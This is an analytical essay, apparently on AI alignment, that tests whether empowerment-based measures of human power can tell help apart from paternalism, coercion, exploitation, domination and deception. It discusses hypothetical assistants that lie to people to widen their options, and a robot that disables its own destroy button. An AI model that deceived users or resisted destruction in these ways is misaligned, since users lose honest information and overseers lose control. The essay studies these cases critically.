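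Some self-binding leaves every option in place. The economist Thomas Schelling described a clinic in Denver where patients with a cocaine addiction could write a letter confessing their drug use. A doctor might address the letter to his licensing board. If a random test found cocaine, the clinic would mail it. Measured in bits of empowerment, this looks the same as the blackmail of the committee member, who could still vote either way while someone held her letters. But the patient wrote the letter for this purpose and asked the clinic to hold it.

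### Do people want to bind themselves, and does it work?

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a milder version of the idea on smokers. Bank employees on the Philippine island of Mindanao approached 2,000 smokers and assigned them at random to three groups. They offered 781 people a contract, 603 a picture of the damage smoking does, and the other 616 neither. Under the contract, a smoker paid money into an account for six months and couldn't withdraw it. Anyone who then passed a urine test for nicotine got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's deposits to charity.

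Eighty-three people signed, 11% of those who got the offer. On average they put in about 550 pesos ($11), roughly a fifth of a month's income. Two thirds of them failed to quit and lost the money.

At twelve months, everyone was asked to take a second, surprise test, with no deposits at stake. People who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, whose pass rate was between 8.9% and 14.7%, depending on what one assumes about people who took no test. In the largest wave of the trial, about 39% of people took no test, though the share was almost the same in every group.

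The contract's effect on the people who signed it can't explain the whole gain. If we count everyone who took no test in that wave as a smoker, about 59 of the 515 people with the offer passed, compared with 45 of 531 in the control group. At the control group's rate, about 44 of the 515 would have passed, which leaves about 15 extra quitters. Only nine of the 59 had signed, so the contract's effect on signers can account for at most nine of those 15. The rest may be chance, or, as Giné and colleagues suggest, the offer alone may have prompted some people to quit. They disclose that two of them have roles at stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online.

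So the trial is better evidence that some people want to bind themselves than that doing so helps them. People seem to want this in other settings too. In an earlier study by Ariely and Wertenbroch that the paper describes, 37 of 51 business students chose binding deadlines for their own assignments. The deadlines improved their work, although the students didn't always set them at the best times.

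### Fencing off irreversible dangers

A small child can't ask for protection in advance. Suppose a garden has eight places to play, and an open gate adds a ninth, the road. Shutting the gate costs the child 0.17 bits today. Leaving it open carries some chance q each day of a fatal accident, after which the child's empowerment is zero for good. If a is the child's empowerment with the gate open, b is the figure with it shut, and γ is the discount from one day to the next, the expected totals are

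gate open: a / (1 − γ(1 − q))

gate shut: b / (1 − γ)

Shutting the gate gives the higher total if

q > (a − b)(1 − γ) / (bγ)

With γ at 0.99, that happens when the daily risk is above about 1 in 1,750. A toddler beside a busy road is surely in more danger than that, so the long-run defence gives the right answer here, and for a sensible reason.

Heitzig and Potham expect a robot that maximises their measure of human power to make much the same trade-off, though they don't analyse the case formally. If the robot could give someone the means to harm themselves, it would weigh the power those means give now against the power the person might lose later. It would provide the means only if it judged that the person most probably wouldn't come to harm.

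### Fewer options for someone who makes mistakes

Restrictions can also help when nothing on the list is dangerous. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that decides how many options, k, to put in front of a person. Each option leads to a different outcome, and the person wants one of them. They choose by a rule that makes better options more likely but allows mistakes. The option they want has weight e^β and each of the others has weight 1, where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Their chance of picking the one they want is

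C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

This falls as the menu grows, because every extra option is another chance to go wrong. All k goals have the same C, so goal-attainment power, ignoring delay, is

I = log₂ (k · C^ζ) = log₂ k + ζ log₂ e^β − ζ log₂ (e^β + k − 1)

The first term rises with k and the last one drags the total down. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1)

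and therefore

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β and ζ both at 2, the best menu has about 6 options.

| Options | Chance of picking the one they want | Goal-attainment power (bits) | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.32 |
| 41 | 16% | 0.00 | 5.36 |

Measured by goal-attainment power, a person with twenty options is hardly better off than a person with two, and a person with 41 is no better off than a person with one. Empowerment keeps rising with the number of options because it doesn't account for mistakes. An assistant that cuts the menu from twenty options to six therefore raises goal-attainment power by 0.44 bits and lowers empowerment by 1.74 bits. The fall in empowerment is permanent if the other fourteen options are gone, but lasts only one step if the person can see them by pressing a "show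 all" button.

The case for the shorter menu is weaker than the table suggests, because someone who is equally likely to want any of the twenty things is less likely to get what they want from it. They get it 28% of the time from the full menu. With six on offer, the thing they want must be among the six and they must also pick it, which happens 6/20 × 60% ≈ 18% of the time. The shorter menu scores higher because ζ is above 1, which gives extra weight to goals a person can attain reliably. With ζ at 1, a longer menu would never reduce goal-attainment power.

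The best length also rises sharply with β, from about 2 options when β is 1 to 19 when β is 3. An assistant that misjudges how error-prone someone is could easily remove options the person would have handled well.

Helping people make fewer mistakes may be better than removing options. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, allow β to depend on the situation, which gives the robot a reason to create situations in which people choose well. If clearer labels raised β from 2 to 3, the person would have 2.40 bits of goal-attainment power with all twenty options still available, more than twice as much as with the six-option menu.

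### Evidence on choice overload

The formula assumes that people make more mistakes when they have more options. Psychologists have studied a related claim, that too many options leave people less satisfied or less willing to choose at all. In a grocery store experiment that Iyengar and Lepper reported in 2000, 30% of shoppers who saw a tasting table with six jams bought a jar, compared with 3% of those who saw 24. In another of their experiments, people who chose a chocolate from 30 were less satisfied with it than people who chose from six (5.5 against 6.3 on a seven-point scale).

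Later attempts to repeat both results failed. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 published and unpublished randomised experiments, with 5,036 participants. The small menus averaged seven options and the large ones 34. The average effect of a larger menu was virtually zero, but results varied considerably between studies.

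An average of zero could mean that menu length hardly matters, or that long menus hurt some people and help others. Some evidence supports the second reading. According to Scheibehenne and colleagues, overload seems to occur only when people have no clear preference beforehand and no option is obviously the best. In some of the studies they review, people who already knew what they liked were more satisfied with larger menus. However, they found no set of conditions that reliably produced overload. In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, a meta-analysis, Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) did find a significant overall effect after accounting for moderating conditions.

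This fits the general idea behind the formula, since someone who knows what they want presumably has a high β. The experiments don't test the formula itself, because they mostly recorded whether people chose and how satisfied they were, not whether they picked something they hadn't meant to. The evidence gives an assistant no general reason to shorten the list for someone it knows nothing about.

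### Asking again before a drastic act

A delay can prevent mistakes without removing any options. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person wants a robot to do either A or B, but gives the wrong order with probability ε. The robot commits in advance to act only after the person gives a command and confirms it k − 1 times in a row. If any confirmation doesn't match the command, the process starts again.

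In any round, all k orders are right with probability (1 − ε)^k and all are wrong with probability ε^k. Otherwise there is another round, with probability r = 1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k. Each round takes k steps, so adding up success in the first round, the second and so on gives

C = γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k r)

The table uses an error rate of 10% and a discount γ of 0.99 per step.

| Orders required | Chance that the robot does the wrong thing | Average steps | C |
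|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.1 | 0.958 |

The person has the most power when the robot asks for confirmation once. The first confirmation removes nearly nine tenths of the errors. A second removes most of the rest, but that is only about one case in a hundred, and the extra waiting reduces the person's power more than avoiding those errors increases it. If the person is in more of a hurry, with γ below about 0.94, the robot should obey without asking. People who make more mistakes don't always benefit from more questions, because they will also often fail to confirm orders they meant.

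A request for confirmation fits the long-run defence best of all these restrictions. After one step nothing has happened, whatever the person ordered, so their one-step empowerment is zero instead of 1 bit. After two steps they can bring about either A or B, so their two-step empowerment is at least 1 bit.

If the ordered act is irreversible, the robot has a further reason to wait, because obeying ends the person's ability to change their mind. By itself, that reason would justify waiting forever, much as the copilot kept the lander hovering. Heitzig and Potham's robot does eventually obey, because otherwise the person could never attain the goal.

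### Someone who wants a narrow life

Suppose a woman wants to give away her savings and join an enclosed religious order, and an assistant helps her apply. With her savings she could live in sixteen different ways, which is 4 bits of empowerment. In the order she could live in only two, which is 1 bit. She knows this, and the quiet is part of what attracts her. The assistant has plainly helped her, even though her empowerment is lower in the first year and every year after. The long-run defence doesn't apply here because it depends on a later gain in empowerment.

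If she can leave the order, her loss at a long horizon is smaller, but it doesn't disappear, because she would leave without her savings. A defender who points out that she can leave also overlooks what she values. She might prefer an order that made leaving harder, because, like Ulysses asking for tight knots, she wants to keep her commitment even when she is tempted to break it.

Goal-attainment power also gives the wrong answer if every possible goal counts equally. Weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, would correct this. If life in the order has a weight of 97% and the other lives share the remaining 3%, then making the first attainable at the expense of the others is a gain of about 5 bits. But the assistant then needs good information about her goals. Heitzig and Potham point out that adjusting how fast the weights respond to evidence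 would move the system along a scale from an agent that only empowers people to an ordinary assistant that pursues their goals.

### Protection against someone's will

The arithmetic for the child and the garden gate also applies to a mountaineer who climbs every day. His equipment adds one way of spending the day to the eight he already has, but each day on the mountain carries a small risk of death. An assistant that locks the equipment away raises his long-run empowerment whenever the daily risk is above 1 in 1,750. Increasing γ to 0.999, which puts more weight on the future, lowers the threshold to about 1 in 17,600. The threshold approaches zero as γ approaches 1, so an assistant that gives the future enough weight would lock away almost anything dangerous.

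The mountaineer, unlike a toddler, understands the risk, has decided that climbing is worth it, and tells the assistant to leave his things alone. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a competent adult's own good is not a sufficient reason to coerce them. One reason is that the mountaineer knows what climbing means to him, whereas in the calculation it is worth 0.17 bits, the same as any other ninth option. A rule that lets others overrule people for their own good is also easy to abuse, since whoever imposes the restriction also estimates the risk.

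But the anti-paternalist doesn't have to show that the man's decision is good. Even if he would come to regret it, the decision is about his own life, and someone who locks the cupboard treats him as unfit to make it. Showing that the lock would increase his total future empowerment doesn't answer this objection, which is about who gets to decide.

Mill did allow interference when someone is unaware of a danger. If a person is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. If the person knows the bridge is risky and still wants to cross, the bystander should let them. An assistant that asks for confirmation follows roughly the same rule. It can ask the mountaineer once whether he means it, tell him about the weather, and then hand over the ropes. Asking for confirmation catches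 slips and misunderstandings but, as an anti-paternalist would want, doesn't prevent a settled choice that other people think foolish.

Ulysses is a harder case for this position than he first appears, because he does object once he is tied to the mast. His earlier order arguably counts for more, since he gave it with a clear head and foresaw that he would try to take it back. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and a crew that ignored every later objection would sometimes hold a man to a mistake. The crew can't use the change in his empowerment to decide which order to follow, because that change would be exactly the same if they had tied him up without his asking.

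Heitzig and Potham's robot might impose a restriction that nobody asked for. In one example, it controls whether two buttons work, one that lets a person pause it and one that lets them destroy it. A working button adds to the person's power by giving them another choice. But the person relies on the robot's help, and destroying the robot would end that help for good. In most of the settings they consider, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working unless, for example, its help is too valuable to interrupt. The robot would then prevent even a person with good reasons to destroy it from doing so, on the grounds that they have more power with it around.

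## Can influence that raises empowerment still wrong the person?

A robot that disables its own destroy button may leave people with more power than they would have without the robot. They could accept this and still object that nobody asked them. Someone can also gain options through a lie, an offer that exploits their need, or a favour that the giver can take back at any time. The empowerment-change test counts all of these as help.

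### A lie that opens doors

Suppose a school-leaver wants a job at the local factory. A careers assistant calculates that a degree would give her more options, so it falsely tells her that the factory has stopped hiring, and she enrols at a university. If the factory job leads to four further jobs and the degree to sixteen, then a few years later she has 4 bits of empowerment instead of 2. The lie didn't remove any option, since the factory was hiring all along.

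She might complain that she wanted the factory job and has no use for the other sixteen. But even if she is glad to have the degree, she can complain that the assistant made the decision for her.

The criteria for manipulation that Klenk (2024) discusses in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* concern how an influence works. One popular criterion is that manipulation is hidden, meaning the victim isn't aware of it and couldn't easily be. This fits the lie about the factory. It fits less well with Klenk's example of a health assistant that looks at someone's purchases and tells them they should be ashamed of the meal they ordered, because the user can see what the assistant is doing. The shaming may still be manipulation if manipulation includes open social pressure. If it works, the user may live longer and be able to do more, but that doesn't change the verdict under either criterion.

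Klenk favours an "indifference criterion". Roughly, a manipulator cares whether the influence works but not whether it gives the other person good reasons. An assistant that only maximises someone's empowerment fits this description rather well, because it scores a true statement and a false one the same if they leave the person with the same options.

In the careers assistant's defence, one can say that it did her good and that only its method was wrong. London and Heidari accept that overriding a competent adult's choice is sometimes a form of assistance. In their example, a man is so absorbed in conversation that he steps onto the wrong train, and his friend drags him off. They think this is justified if four conditions hold:

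1. The friend knows what the man would choose if he were well informed and thinking clearly.
2. The man is unaware of a fact that would lead him to choose it.
3. There is no way to tell him in the circumstances.
4. The burden on him doesn't outweigh the risk of letting him go wrong.

The careers assistant fails the third condition because it could have told her what graduates go on to do. If she had enrolled because of that information, her empowerment would have risen by the same 2 bits.

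### When true beliefs lead to a worse result

Heitzig and Potham warn that their own proposal could lead to deception. An AI system that maximises their measure of human power might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, when true beliefs would make everyone's goals harder to attain. They have in mind coordination games and dilemmas in which most equilibria are bad. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. They don't work through an example, but one is easy to construct.

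Suppose two neighbours could buy a boat together. Each decides alone whether to pay for half, and the payment is not refundable. The table gives the number of places each could travel to afterwards, with the first neighbour's number first.

| | Second neighbour pays | Second neighbour keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| First neighbour pays | 8, 8 | 1, 4 |
| First neighbour keeps the money | 4, 1 | 4, 4 |

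If p is the chance that the other neighbour pays, paying gives an average of 8p + (1 − p) places and not paying gives 4. Someone who wants as many places as possible will therefore pay only if p is above 3/7, about 43%. There is one equilibrium in which both pay and another in which neither does. Suppose earlier plans have fallen through, so each neighbour correctly expects the other to keep the money. Neither pays, and they have four places each.

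An assistant that carries messages between them tells each that the other has already paid. Both pay, and each can then reach eight places instead of four, so each one's empowerment rises from 2 bits to 3. Goal-attainment power rises by the same amount if they can reach every place reliably and delay doesn't matter.

It is hard to say who has lost anything. Each neighbour wanted the boat and would have paid earlier if sure the other would too. Heitzig and Potham write that it isn't clear whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power overall.

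But the assistant could have got the same result honestly, with 3 bits for each neighbour, by holding each payment and returning it unless the other arrived. If the honest arrangement takes one step longer, with γ at 0.99 and ζ at 2, it lowers each neighbour's goal-attainment power by about 0.03 bits, so the lie scores slightly higher. The lie also adds a risk that neither neighbour agreed to. If one of them realises it is a lie and keeps the money, the other is left with one place.

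Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a regulariser to the system's objective, a penalty that would grow with the divergence between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the system's own model predicts. They expect this to discourage the system from lying about what others will do and to encourage it to share its model.

The penalty would mostly not apply to the lie about the boat. Once both neighbours have heard the lie, each expects the other to pay, and both do, so their beliefs about each other's behaviour are correct. The penalty doesn't cover the false claim that the other neighbour had already paid. At most, it would apply between the first message and the second, when one neighbour expects a payment that the other isn't yet planning to make.

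The penalty works better when the false belief stays false. Suppose one payment buys a smaller boat that both neighbours can use, so if only one pays, the payer can reach 2 places and the other 10. Suppose also that the neighbours are fair-minded, and each is willing to pay if the other is at least 80% likely to. Someone who cared only about their own options would never pay, whatever they believed. Even a willing neighbour finds the money only 70% of the time. If the assistant tells them the true figure, neither agrees to pay, and each has 2 bits of empowerment. If it tells them the figure is 90%, both agree, and each averages about 2.56 bits.

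Here the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief and the truth is about 0.17 bits per person, and the gain is 0.56. If the penalty is subtracted from the gain, lying is no longer worthwhile once the penalty's weight exceeds about 3.3. The regulariser therefore discourages false beliefs, but a system will still lie if the gain in power is large enough.

### Offers that exploit need

Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) discusses a mother who can't afford the only surgery that would save her child's life. A millionaire offers to pay for it if she will sleep with him. His offer raises the number of possible outcomes from one to two, so her one-step empowerment rises from zero to 1 bit. If he had paid the hospital unconditionally instead, there would still have been only one possible outcome, though a far better one. Her one-step empowerment would have stayed at zero, so a one-step test would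 rank the gift below the offer.

Feinberg calls this a "freedom-enhancing coercive offer". He accepts that it adds to the mother's freedom by opening an option that was closed. He thinks it still coerces her, because the millionaire has arranged her options so that she has no tolerable alternative to doing what he wants. In Feinberg's view, coercion does not always reduce a person's freedom overall. If he is right, this is another case of coercion without a fall in empowerment.

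Feinberg then has to explain why ordinary offers don't coerce. Someone who leaves a satisfactory job in New York for a better-paid one in Houston is choosing between two good things, whereas the mother is choosing between two evils, one much worse than the other. A college athlete may find it just as hard to turn down several million dollars to go professional, but he would still have a decent life if he refused, so Feinberg calls that offer enticing rather than coercive.

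The size of the gap between the two alternatives can mislead, as Alan Fuchs shows in an example that Feinberg quotes. The mother goes to a men's club to beg for the money and meets four millionaires. The first wants sex, the second wants her to undress, the third asks for a kiss, and the fourth asks her to pour him a brandy. In the table, the child's death counts as a harm of 15 and the first demand as a harm of 10, as in one of Feinberg's illustrations. The other numbers are invented.

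| Demand | Cost to her | Gap between the alternatives | Sum of both costs | Change in one-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10 | 5 | 25 | +1 bit |
| Undressing | 6 | 9 | 21 | +1 bit |
| A kiss | 3 | 12 | 18 | +1 bit |
| Pouring a brandy | 1 | 14 | 16 | +1 bit |

The smaller the demand, the larger the gap and the harder it is to refuse. Yet hardly anyone would say that the man who wants a brandy is the most coercive of the four. Feinberg agrees and says the sum of the two costs, or the cost of her best alternative, is usually a better guide to how coerced she is. The change in empowerment is the same for all four. If all the offers are open at once, she has five possible outcomes, or 2.32 bits of empowerment, and the first millionaire would lower that by 0.32 bits if he withdrew his offer.

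Many philosophers deny that the millionaire coerces her. As Kiener explains, they hold that only threats coerce, and his proposal, like the travel agent's, is an offer when measured against what would normally happen. David Zimmerman allows that some offers coerce, but only if the person making the offer is actively keeping the other from something better. For example, an employer might offer a badly paid job while preventing the worker from looking elsewhere. The millionaire caused neither the illness nor the price of the surgery. But if he ought to pay for the surgery anyway, his proposal is a threat when measured against a moral baseline.

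The offer might also be exploitative without being coercive. Feinberg describes a town where a chemical company's waste has made people's homes almost worthless, and a dealer with no connection to the company buys them from the desperate owners for very little. The dealer has threatened nobody, and given the circumstances the owners' consent is voluntary. Feinberg thinks the state may still have grounds to step in because the deal is so unfair. London and Heidari likewise allow that an offer can be impermissible because it breaches a standard of fairness, even if it adds an option and a fully informed person freely accepts it. Some would set that standard by dividing the gains as an ideal market would, and others by giving the largest share to whoever is worse off.

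An offer that leaves everything else unchanged can't lower empowerment, however bad the price, so the test can't detect this kind of unfairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off, from exploitation that benefits both sides. The test could at best detect the harmful kind. The dealer's low price would count as a loss if the test compared it with a fair price, but then someone would have to decide what price is fair.

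A third view is that many such deals aren't wrong. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that in many standard cases of exploitation the consent is probably valid, and that if valid consent makes a deal permissible, these deals are permissible. The nonworseness problem is the puzzle of how buying the houses could be worse than leaving the owners with nothing, if the dealer may walk away and the owners prefer his price to nothing and agree to it.

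This puzzle is less troubling in the mother's case, because the millionaire may not be entitled to walk away. Someone who can save a child's life at trivial cost arguably has to do so. The mother's consent is also more doubtful than that of most people who sell a house too cheaply. The argument has more force for low-wage jobs, where it is less obvious that the employer owes anyone a job.

Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, argues that employment can be wrongfully exploitative even if both sides consent and benefit, and that it can still be right for third parties not to prevent it. The same could be true of the millionaire's offer. An assistant that screened the mother's messages and deleted his offer would protect her from an insult, but it would also take away what may be the child's only chance. The rise in her empowerment is a reason for the assistant to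 let the message through, though it doesn't excuse the man for sending it.

### Options that someone else can take back

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. His standard example is an enslaved man whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. The master could change his mind tomorrow, and nothing would stop him. On Pettit's account, one person dominates another to the extent that they are able to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not they do. Interference is arbitrary, roughly, if the dominating person can choose whether to interfere and nothing forces them to consider the other's interests or opinions.

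Suppose a researcher has one room in a building, and the owner lets her use seven more. She can also criticise him in public or keep quiet. With one room she had two outcomes, or 1 bit of empowerment. With eight rooms and a lease that protects her access, she would have 8 × 2 = 16 outcomes, or 4 bits. But suppose she has no lease, and the owner would take back the seven rooms if she criticised him. She then has nine outcomes, or 3.17 bits, because she can keep quiet and use any of the eight rooms, or criticise him and use only one. That is 2.17 bits more than she had before the favour, and 0.83 bits less than she would have with the lease.

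So empowerment does detect some of what worries Pettit. Carter and Kramer answer him much as they answer Steiner, by counting combinations of options. The researcher here can no longer combine criticising the owner with keeping all the rooms.

Suppose the owner is too easygoing to mind criticism. The researcher then has 4 bits of empowerment even without a lease. Pettit would say that the owner still dominates her, because he could throw her out for any reason or none. That power doesn't lower her empowerment, which depends on what he would do rather than what he could do. Pettit has also argued that if only likely interference mattered, people could free themselves by flattering the powerful into leaving them alone. If the researcher charms a touchy owner into tolerating her, her empowerment rises from 3.17 bits to 4, even though he can still throw her out whenever he likes.

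She may also not know how easygoing he is, and watch her words just in case. Channel capacity doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on what she believes. Goal-attainment power can reflect it, which gives Heitzig and Potham's robot a reason to make commitments. They prove, for one perfectly rational person, that the robot never loses by committing in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway, and usually gains, because someone who knows how the robot will react can plan better. A lease would likewise help the researcher plan, and it would also answer Pettit's complaint, since the owner could no longer evict her at will. However, the robot commits itself only because that makes people better at attaining their goals, and it chooses the terms.

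Heitzig and Potham also suggest a way to stop people from depending too heavily on the robot. Designers could make it plan as though, at every step, it had a small chance of breaking down or of turning into an agent that minimises human power. Options that depend on the robot would then count for less than options that people hold independently. Suppose the robot can either unlock eight rooms for someone whenever she asks, or teach her to open six of them herself. If it breaks down, the person who relied on it is left with two rooms. With δ as the chance that it has broken down, relying on the robot gives her an average of

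3(1 − δ) + 1 · δ = 3 − 2δ

bits, and learning to open the doors gives her log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58. Teaching her is better once δ is above about 21%. A breakdown risk of 1% a day reaches that level in 24 days.

This comes fairly close to Pettit's idea, because the designers choose the assumed risk, which need not match the robot's actual reliability. But it treats dependence as a risk, which becomes negligible if the assumed chance is low enough. Pettit thinks that a master still dominates even if he is certain to stay kind.

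The balance of power can also shift while everyone gains options. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that shares its research findings with people who can't understand some of them. The people gain power, but the robot gains more. Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether this is a problem as long as people are gaining. On Pettit's account this may well be a problem, because a wider gap could make it easier for the robot to interfere with people and harder for people to stop it.

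The owner can fairly reply that the researcher is better off with eight rooms than with one, and that everyone depends on other people. Pettit accepts such dependence, but wants people who are subject to a power to have some control over it, for instance through a lease and a court that will enforce it. If the owner has wronged the researcher, the wrong lies in the terms on which she holds the rooms. It matters whether he could easily have given her a lease, and whether he withheld one to keep her dependent on him. As long as he would never evict her, her empowerment is 4 bits whatever his reasons were.

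## Can deception be detected if every option stays open?

The lie about the factory gave the school-leaver more options. Many other lies leave a person's options unchanged and affect only what the person believes, and therefore what they choose.

### A prize behind one of two doors

Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and a person can open only one door but doesn't know where the prize is. The assistant knows it is on the right. It can keep quiet, tell the truth, or say the prize is on the left. The person can open either door whatever the assistant says, so their empowerment is 1 bit in every case.

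Channel capacity depends on where each door leads, which a lie doesn't change. The lie changes how likely the person is to pick each door, but this doesn't affect capacity, because capacity is a maximum over all the ways they could choose.

Effective empowerment depends on what the person actually does, so it responds to the lie. In this example, where each action has a certain outcome, it equals the uncertainty about the person's choice:

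h(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂ (1 − r)

where r is the chance that they open the door the assistant names. Without a message they choose evenly, which gives 1 bit. If they believe the assistant, r is 1 and effective empowerment is zero. But the formula doesn't include the location of the prize, so the truth has exactly the same effect as the lie.

| What the assistant says | Capacity (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) | Chance of the prize |
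|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A lie that the person believes | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| A truth that the person believes | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| A lie that the person follows 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 10% |
| A truth that the person follows 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 90% |

Capacity does not detect the lie. Effective empowerment detects the assistant's influence on the person, but if the empowerment-change test used it, the test would count honest advice as coercion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's old and new behaviour also fails to distinguish lies from honest advice, since it is 1 bit whether the person believes a lie or the truth. The person's chance of getting the prize does distinguish them, but an assistant can use it only if it knows that the person wants the prize.

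A lie can even raise effective empowerment. Suppose the person saw someone put the prize on the right and is certain to go there, so their effective empowerment is zero. The assistant falsely claims that somebody has moved the prize several times since. The person stops trusting what they saw and picks a door at random. Their effective empowerment rises to 1 bit, so the test counts the lie as help, even though their chance of getting the prize falls from 100% to 50%.

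### Could capacity include the prize?

A defender of capacity might say that we are counting the wrong outcomes. Suppose the prize is placed behind one of two doors at random each day, and we count only whether the person wins it. Without a message, each door has the prize half the time, so the person's choice doesn't affect their chance of winning and capacity is zero. If the assistant always names the right door, the person can win by following its advice or lose by choosing the other door, so capacity is 1 bit.

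But capacity is also 1 bit if the assistant always names the wrong door, because the person could win by doing the opposite. If it names the right door with probability q, capacity is 1 − h(q), which is 0.53 bits whether the assistant is right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time. A consistent liar therefore counts as helpful compared with a silent assistant. The person would have to know that the assistant lies to benefit from its answers, but capacity doesn't depend on what they know.

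Another defence is to add up empowerment over the whole episode, as in the calculation for bystanders. If the prize is money, someone who wins it might be able to go to eight places afterwards, while someone who doesn't can go to only two. The person then ends up with 1 bit of empowerment after the lie, 3 bits after the truth, and an average of 2 bits with no message. This total distinguishes the lie from the truth because calculating it requires predicting which door the person will open.

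However, the total detects only the lost money, not the deception. If the prize is a letter from an old friend, which opens no new options for the person, the total is the same whatever the assistant says. Judged by the total, the lie to the school-leaver also counts as helping.

Locking the right-hand door would keep the person from the prize just as surely as the lie does, and it would lower capacity from 1 bit to zero. Someone who doubts the lie can still open the right-hand door, which is some reason to treat the two differently. But a person with no reason to doubt the lie loses the prize either way.

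### Deceiving the senses

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's original definition of empowerment counts what an agent's sensors register, and a deceiver may control what a person perceives. Suppose the person wears a headset that should show a red room on the left and a blue one on the right.

If the headset shows a colour at random, the picture doesn't depend on which door the person chose, and the sensor-based capacity falls from 1 bit to zero. A headset that always swaps the colours deceives the person every time, but capacity stays at 1 bit because the two choices still produce two different pictures. If the headset also shows the walls changing brightness whenever the person waves, though waving has no effect on the real walls, there are four possible pictures and capacity rises to 2 bits.

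So the sensor-based definition detects interference that makes it harder for someone to perceive the effects of their actions. This could help detect deception, which often involves hiding the results of someone's choices. But blindfolding a friend before a surprise party also lowers their capacity. The definition also misses consistent illusions, which don't lower capacity, and the spoken lie about the prize, because after hearing it the person still sees red if they go left and blue if they go right.

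### Interfering with options or with decisions

A distinction in the philosopher Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) helps explain these results. Raz held that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves the options alone and distorts how the person makes decisions or forms preferences and goals. He thought that both subject one person's will to another's. If Raz is right about manipulation, a test that measures only options will miss it, even if it measures them perfectly.

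Some familiar tactics don't fit neatly on either side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten ways one person, Irving, might get another, Tonya, to do what he wants. He could exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. None of these changes what she can do. But he could also threaten to sulk or end their friendship if she refuses, which interferes with her options by making refusal worse. People call this manipulation too, or emotional blackmail. Like the committee member's letters, the threat needn't reduce the number of outcomes she can bring about.

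Most definitions of manipulation describe it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each kind of definition fits some of the tactics poorly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of Irving's tactics completely bypasses Tonya's reasoning in the way people imagine subliminal advertising does. Defining manipulation as hidden influence covers more cases, but it doesn't fit nagging and guilt trips well, because people usually notice them.

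Manipulation doesn't require a false statement either. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told that 90% of patients survive it than if told that 10% die. Both descriptions are accurate, and the patient can accept or refuse either way. Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who picks the first description to steer the patient is manipulating them. Capacity is 1 bit under both descriptions, so it can't help settle the question.

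### Definitions for AI systems

Whether a computer program can intend to deceive anyone is a difficult question. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, avoid it by adapting a definition from research on animal signals. On their account, a system deceives a person if:

1. The person registers something from the system, which can include its silence.
2. The person responds in a way that benefits the system and would be appropriate if the signal meant that X was true.
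3. X is not true.

"Benefit" here means the system does better by its own objective, for instance by earning more reward in training. If the assistant earns reward whenever the person goes left, falsely telling them the prize is on the left is deception. If it names the wrong door and gains nothing, that is an error. Kenton and colleagues distinguish deception from error because designers can change what a system gains from, whereas errors have many causes and may be impossible to eliminate.

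White lies count as deception on this account, because the definition doesn't depend on whether the person benefits. If an assistant rewarded for increasing someone's empowerment lied to the school-leaver about the factory, it would therefore be deceiving her, even if she ended up glad to have her degree.

The definition also covers an assistant that stays silent because it benefits when the person loses, if the person takes the silence to mean that the assistant doesn't know where the prize is. The empowerment-change test shows no change from this silence when the reference case is an inactive assistant.

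Carroll and colleagues follow the more usual view that deception requires an intention to cause a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. The two accounts differ when a faulty camera misleads the assistant about where the prize is. If the assistant then names the left door and earns reward when the person opens it, it deceives them on Kenton and colleagues' definition. It doesn't on the usual view, because it thinks what it says is true.

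To identify intent, Carroll and colleagues look for signs that a system plans how its behaviour will serve some objective. One approach they suggest is to check whether the system adapts to keep its influence when circumstances change. For example, the assistant could meet a contrarian who always does the opposite of what it says. If it switches from "left" to "right" and so still gets the person through the left-hand door, it is presumably choosing its words for their effect. This tests the assistant's behaviour, so the number of open doors does not matter.

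Both papers treat manipulation as broader than deception. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, someone who doesn't want a friend to board a plane tells them about recent crashes, all of which really happened. Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition, but describe four things that one might include:

- **Incentives:** whether influencing people increases the system's reward in training.
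- **Intent:** whether the system plans to influence them.
- **Covertness:** how far they are unaware of what it is doing.
- **Harm:** whether it leaves them worse off.

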